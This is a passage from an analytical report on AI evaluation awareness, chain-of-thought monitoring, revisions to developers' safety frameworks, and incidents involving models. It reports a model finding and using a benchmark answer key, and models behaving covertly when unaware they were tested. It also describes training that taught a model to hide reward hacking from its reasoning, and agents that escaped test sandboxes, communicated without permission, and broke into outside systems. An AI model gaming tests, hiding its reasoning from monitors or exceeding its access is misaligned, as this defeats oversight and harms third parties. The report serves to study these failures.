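These scores show what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. A model could also answer dishonestly. The writing style of the records affects the scores too. In one comparison, every model rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

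Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. The rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card (the report Anthropic published with the model), which Li and colleagues cite. Anthropic had trained this model on scenarios resembling its blackmail test.

A fall in these remarks is harder to interpret. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures that the UK AI Security Institute obtained for two later models and Anthropic published in a system card:

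| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about 80%, when it had more than tripled.

### Signs inside the model

A third approach is to look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate that activity into text. Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults. It also found them in 16% of a test of destructive behaviour in coding, and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to take part.

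Those figures come from Anthropic's research on the method. Separately, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model put its recognition of a test into words in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they mention it. The figures support this only loosely because they come from different tests. The comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is better evidence. Real coding sessions would also be a fairer comparison with SWE-bench than ordinary conversations are.

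Methods that read internal activity may be unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a record against which to check whether other methods could detect the recognition. They tried ten simple classifiers, 22 readouts from a second method, and a model trained to answer questions about internal activity. None consistently beat chance, even though the test cues were obvious. They did not try Anthropic's autoencoders, so the 26% figure may still be sound, but it is better treated as an estimate than as a precise count.

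Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. The model had not failed the evaluator's tests, but a good result would have been weak evidence that it was aligned.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

In March 2026 Anthropic described a case from BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

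Vishwarupe and colleagues describe similar evidence on covert behaviour from OpenAI and Apollo Research. Models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised the test.

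Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff tested reasoning models with publicly available weights. They compared answers given with and without a remark about being tested, and also inserted such remarks into the reasoning. The remarks changed the models' behaviour on benchmarks very little. But Aranguri and Bloom found that the same kind of remark made Kimi K2.5, another reasoning model with public weights, refuse more requests on a safety test.

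Nayan and colleagues found that three things varied separately across 37 models from seven families: a model's internal signal that it was being tested, its ability to detect a test, and how easily researchers could manipulate that detection. Detection depended largely on the test's format, and training to follow instructions mattered more than a model's size. Kaplan concludes more broadly that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The finding about size conflicts with an earlier study of four model families, in which awareness of being tested rose predictably as models grew.

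The results may differ because a model often has no reason to answer an ordinary question differently in a test, but has more reason to change its behaviour when the test tempts it to do something its developers would punish. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may also behave worse than it would in a real one. High evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to check a behaviour test, but it does not show that the test's result is wrong, or in which direction.

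### More realistic tests and narrower claims

One remedy is to make tests from real conversations. In 2025 Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from such conversations and having the new model write its own. The model then sees a question that a real person asked, but most of the conversation is still in the style of an older model. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine messages did not remove the effect of that style on their scores. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which evaluators may not have before a release.

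Researchers can also try to make a model behave during a test as if it were in use. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to do this. The researchers also knew which difference to remove because they had created it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that developers claim less from test results. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim that it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in real use would be 25% and the claim would be false.

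They also prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the tasks resemble tests and half resemble real use, both models average 50%. Running more of the same tasks would not distinguish the models, but reporting a score for each half would.

Under this proposal, a developer who has seen a model do something can still claim that the model can do it. A claim about how often the model does it becomes weaker, and a claim that deception stays below some limit may be reversed. The reasoning is sound, but it means developers can claim the least about deception, the behaviour that worries them most. Some tests have no counterpart in real use, so nobody can estimate the differential for them.

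### Why written reasoning was informative

Reading a model's reasoning seemed to avoid some of these problems. It became much more useful when developers introduced reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it does better on hard problems when it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. A harmful plan that needed many steps would therefore probably leave traces in the text.

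OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's written reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the same advantage in practical settings. It adds that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

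*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) describes monitoring models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. It recommends using this method alongside others, and that developers consider how their decisions might affect it.

In March 2026 the outlook was still fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The researchers thought a model that couldn't do this would probably also struggle to hide its intentions. No model complied in more than 15.4% of cases. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it.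 Reinforcement learning cut one small model's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. The reassurance also applied to fewer models than it seemed to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than that of any current model he compared it with. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test did not yet exist.

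### Google's training accident

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which developers penalised the model for taking shortcuts, or reward hacking. The penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

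If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A developer who judged the penalty by how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have thought it was working.

Google also did a similar run after it had stopped the penalty from seeing the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the same mistake might have a larger or smaller effect on a leading model.

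Baker and colleagues had found a similar result in a 2025 experiment, which Kaplan summarises. They deliberately penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, and it kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. The Google run showed that a developer could create the same problem by mistake, even after researchers had warned against it.

Written reasoning may become less revealing even if training does not penalise it directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that grades only the answer can still change the written reasoning.

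### Better models need to write less down

A developer can avoid Google's accident by checking its training software, but other causes of less revealing reasoning are part of how developers make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two of the conditions that had made written reasoning informative: models could not solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and they had little control over what they wrote.

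Both conditions are weakening. Models that learned to predict text more accurately in their initial training could reason more without writing it down, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect stand-ins for how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but conclude that this monitoring will become harder as developers make models more intelligent.

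The effect of reinforcement learning on control probably depends on the kind of training, which could explain why the November finding seems to contradict OpenAI's March result. The tenfold drop in March came from one small model trained on mathematics, and the November summary states only that reinforcement learning can increase control. A developer would therefore need to measure control again for each new model instead of relying on the trend from the last one. OpenAI had promised in March to do roughly this in its system cards.

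The link with text prediction is harder to avoid, because better prediction is one of the main aims of initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for this link and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. draganover also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more unwritten reasoning.

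OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-signed the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported this change but released the model anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that newer models are generally becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

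Training might reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its subsequent answer. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been degraded in this way.

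Some developers would have to change a rule to adopt this approach. OpenAI has committed not to train the reasoning of its leading models directly, because it fears results like Google's. Bakker and Anwar do train reasoning directly, but they reward informative reasoning and do not penalise admissions. No one has tested whether that difference is enough to avoid such results in a much more capable model, which can do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

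## 2023 to 2026: how AI developers rewrote their safety rules

Safety frameworks are the closest thing in AI to a written doctrine. They cover far more of what a developer will do when a model becomes dangerous than OpenAI's promise not to directly train its models' reasoning, which concerns a single technique. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a framework, much as historians compare field manuals. The leading developers have all revised their frameworks since 2023, and critics accuse Anthropic of loosening its rules just as those rules began to matter.

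### Anthropic's first two versions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The policy described AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3) in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because models that needed them were still several generations away, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3. The promise to pause therefore also covered safeguards that nobody had yet specified.

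After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and admitted some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field could not show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models noticeably more dangerous.

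Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams put frequent tests ahead of good ones. It also dropped the fixed safety margin and the list of prescribed tests, which new research could make obsolete. Instead, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The policy still committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

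Under the same version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more testing. The version also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two, setting the lower one at full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

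### A precaution in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It has since called this kind of uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials finish too late to settle the question. In such cases Anthropic applies the stricter safeguards.

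Anthropic's safety policy provides the best evidence that a rule written for future models can work. About 20 months after the policy's first version, Anthropic had built classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the policy with pushing it to do so.

Anthropic had also just made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4. The ASL-3 security rules already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of changes that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting round the safeguards than from an employee stealing the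 model. This reason is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change months earlier.

### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research. It added that ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

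Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.
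- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had made little progress.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The argument behind these changes is that if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

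The new policy keeps thresholds, but the main document is now a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

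A report of this kind suits ambiguous evidence better than a yes-or-no threshold does, because it can combine test results with what Anthropic knows about its safeguards and its models' behaviour. But it gives the company more discretion, because no particular result requires it to stop.

Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, but they depend on its competitors' progress and safeguards. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If a competitor close behind has weak safeguards, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic, it doesn't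 promise to delay and says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic has since had trouble defining "highly capable". In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, not in researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In October, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. METR used a different baseline, so its estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it was close enough for the exact definition to matter.

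### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the current version in April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that as models become more capable, safety will increasingly depend on real-world safeguards. The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

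OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework drew criticism similar to the AI Now Institute's criticism of Anthropic, discussed below. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, could now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because it did not fit the new criteria. Mowshowitz found that reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

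The framework did affect OpenAI's work in August 2026. The night before publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) also mentions a two-week pause in OpenAI's training, reported after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can evidently still pause work even though their rivals carry on.

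Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The new version also covered models that might resist being shut down, and extended formal safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research. An update in April 2026 added lower thresholds to detect less extreme risks sooner. The stated reasons were experience with earlier versions and advice from outside experts.

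### How often the rules and the models changed

The table compares how often each developer revised its framework with how often it released a major model, from its first framework to the end of 2025. It counts leading general-purpose models from Claude 2.1 to Claude Opus 4.5, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.

| Developer | Framework revisions | Median gap between versions | Major models | Median gap between models |
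|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 5.5 months | 9 | 3 months |
| OpenAI | 1 | 16 months | 8 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 8 months | 3 | 6 months |

All three developers released models more often than they revised their rules, though the numbers are small and would change somewhat with a different choice of models. Anthropic then made five revisions between February and July 2026, which lowers its median gap between revisions over the whole period to about six weeks. But four of those were limited changes to version 3. Its two complete overhauls came 13 and 16 months after the versions they replaced.

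Slow revision isn't necessarily a fault, since a good framework should fit more than one model. The US Army's 1986 AirLand Battle doctrine was still useful in 1991. Frequent revision can also mean that a developer is fixing definitions it should have tested before publishing them.

### Learning or retreat

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as giving the company flexibility it needs. He was responding to a list of nine criticisms, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. One was that the new RSP had abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer even though they disadvantaged Anthropic. The most relevant, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was to delay the general release of its first Mythos-class models.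 Anthropic had them in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them.

The critics answer that developers should keep a promise even when doing so becomes difficult. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that summary did not make the commitment depend on what competitors did. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing. She also thought its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

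The dispute grew in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The organisers complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares and some people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

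Anthropic weakened its safety rules on the pause in version 3, but it is unfair to say it did so quietly. It announced the new version publicly, explained its reasons at length and keeps the old versions online.

The timing of a rule change can help show whether a developer learned something or retreated from a commitment. A change made well before the old rule would have restricted the developer is more likely to reflect new knowledge, while one made afterwards looks like a way to avoid the restriction.

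| Change | Timing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens its testing interval (October 2024) | After it had missed the old deadline by three days |
| OpenAI allows high-risk models with safeguards (April 2025) | Two months before it reported that its models were approaching High in biology |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| Anthropic ends its unilateral pause commitment (February 2026) | Before it had found that any model required a pause, but two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out a research threshold |

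Only the least important of these changes came after the old rule had applied. This is weaker evidence in the developers' favour than it seems, because each of the other changes came shortly before the old rule might have mattered. A developer knows its own test results and release plans, so it can often foresee a restriction. The test works better if it also covers whether the developer already expected the old rule to restrict it.

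The OpenAI case is also less clear than it looks from the dates. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored a model's risk both before and after safeguards, so the framework might have allowed the models of June 2025 anyway. Anthropic's change of February 2026 is harder to excuse on timing, since it came in the same month as the first Mythos-class models. But Anthropic then held those models back from general release, though no rule clearly required it to, so its weaker commitment did not obviously make it less careful in the next important case. The RAF's response to the Butt Report was similarly mixed.

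In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants progress to slow and proposes laws that would apply to every developer. In the meantime, Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a period of rapid self-improvement would include six model generations, so the waits would total 84 days.

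### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to assessing their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it is no longer adequate.

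Developers have responded to these laws with separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but it still bases its own practice on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its RSP. Calvin objects that this compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. If a law punishes developers for breaking their own rules, they may promise less in the document it covers.

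A duty to update also does not prevent a developer from weakening its rules. California requires a published justification, and Anthropic gave one for version 3. Publishing the reasons at least helps outsiders judge the change.

Anthropic's record suggests that fixed rules force a developer to change either its safeguards or the rules themselves, depending largely on how hard the rules are to meet. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 with reasonable effort, so the rule led it to build better safeguards. It feared that it could not meet the higher levels alone, so it rewrote the rules. Annual reviews put much less pressure on a developer. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic or OpenAI could release about four major models between compulsory reviews.

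## 2024 to 2026: how bad news reached AI developers

A rule that makes developers review their safety frameworks helps only if someone has noticed that a practice no longer works and can get others to act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of these discoveries came months after the first signs. Sociologists who study accidents have a theory about why such delays happen.

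### Normalisation of deviance

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had seen that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that built the boosters warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather, but managers overruled them.

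The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that decision and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because nothing terrible happens. The standard slips a little after each success, whereas in doctrinal failure the rules stay the same while conditions change. In her account, the people who approved the launch were competent, followed the procedures and sincerely believed it was safe.

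*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies. It also draws on two other disasters, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and describes four mechanisms.

The first is production pressure, which makes safety checks feel like delays and gradually shifts the burden of proof. NASA once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, saw a similar shift in a company post about safety. He thought the post leaned towards releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

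False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. If a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, its developer trusts both the model and the tests more. Stricter tests for the next model then become harder to justify, even though that model is more capable and the old record is weaker evidence about it.

Structural secrecy occurs when people in different teams see different things and reporting lines keep some of that information from those with the authority to act. It can happen without anyone hiding anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had used informal workarounds for small faults for years without reporting them systematically.

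The last mechanism is weakened independent oversight. Boeing's own employees, acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues compare this to how AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

The paper examines only disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. It acknowledges that it can therefore show how drift works but not how often drift leads to disaster. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries covered, from aviation to healthcare, but those studies had set out to apply the theory. If the mechanisms are that common, many organisations must operate with them for years without a catastrophe.

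Barkett and colleagues concede that much of their evidence about AI, including the revisions of safety frameworks, would look the same if companies were learning. AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though the paper argues that awareness alone does not stop the drift.

### The warning OpenAI saw in May

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

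OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams had seen an agent use the unauthorised message board, and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the faults it knew about and let the tests resume. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

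The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. A day later, OpenAI's investigators realised that its own agents were responsible.

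The public also learned of this in stages. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the alert, but the statement did not mention that staff had seen signs in May. The people who wrote it may not have known. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. The May sighting became public on 26 August.

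The lost warning is a clear case of structural secrecy, because one team had information that another needed. False assurance probably also contributed, since OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound. The evidence for production pressure is weaker. OpenAI restarted the tests within days of the July outage, but a company in no hurry might have done the same if it believed it had fixed the problem.

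OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of its training and most internal coding work, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

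OpenAI now requires the monitors whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also written clearer rules about who must be told about a concern and who can stop a run. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened at NASA.

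### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open.

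The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months but needed only two days to find it once it looked. Like the photographs behind the Butt Report, the records existed before anyone checked them systematically. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either. The review missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August after gathering transcripts for METR.

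Anthropic then introduced a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved some teams to other work and required them to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles.

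In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did for cybersecurity tests. It has since stopped doing so, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

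On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which led to a public dispute. The model was making up and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

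Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". In each of its searches, Anthropic looked only for problems like the one the previous incident had revealed. The July review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found the tip. A later search covered other kinds of test too, but Anthropic was looking for models that had escaped their test environments, and Haiku had not needed to escape.

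### Staff who objected

Employees can raise concerns before an incident happens, but several safety researchers have left OpenAI, either because they decided they could do more from outside or because they had to. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, left in May and accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Another former employee, William Saunders, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

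Barkett and colleagues find the pattern Vaughan described in several such accounts, in which standards eroded as release after release caused no visible harm. They suggest comparing the accounts with the dates of policy changes and competitors' releases. That comparison would help because people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of the staff, and colleagues who thought the standards were adequate had little reason to say so in public.

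The dispute of October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

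Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing what the researchers shared. But the effect on their former colleagues may be the same whoever was right. The three wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the next team to notice something odd may be slower to report it.

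### What outside evaluators can see and publish

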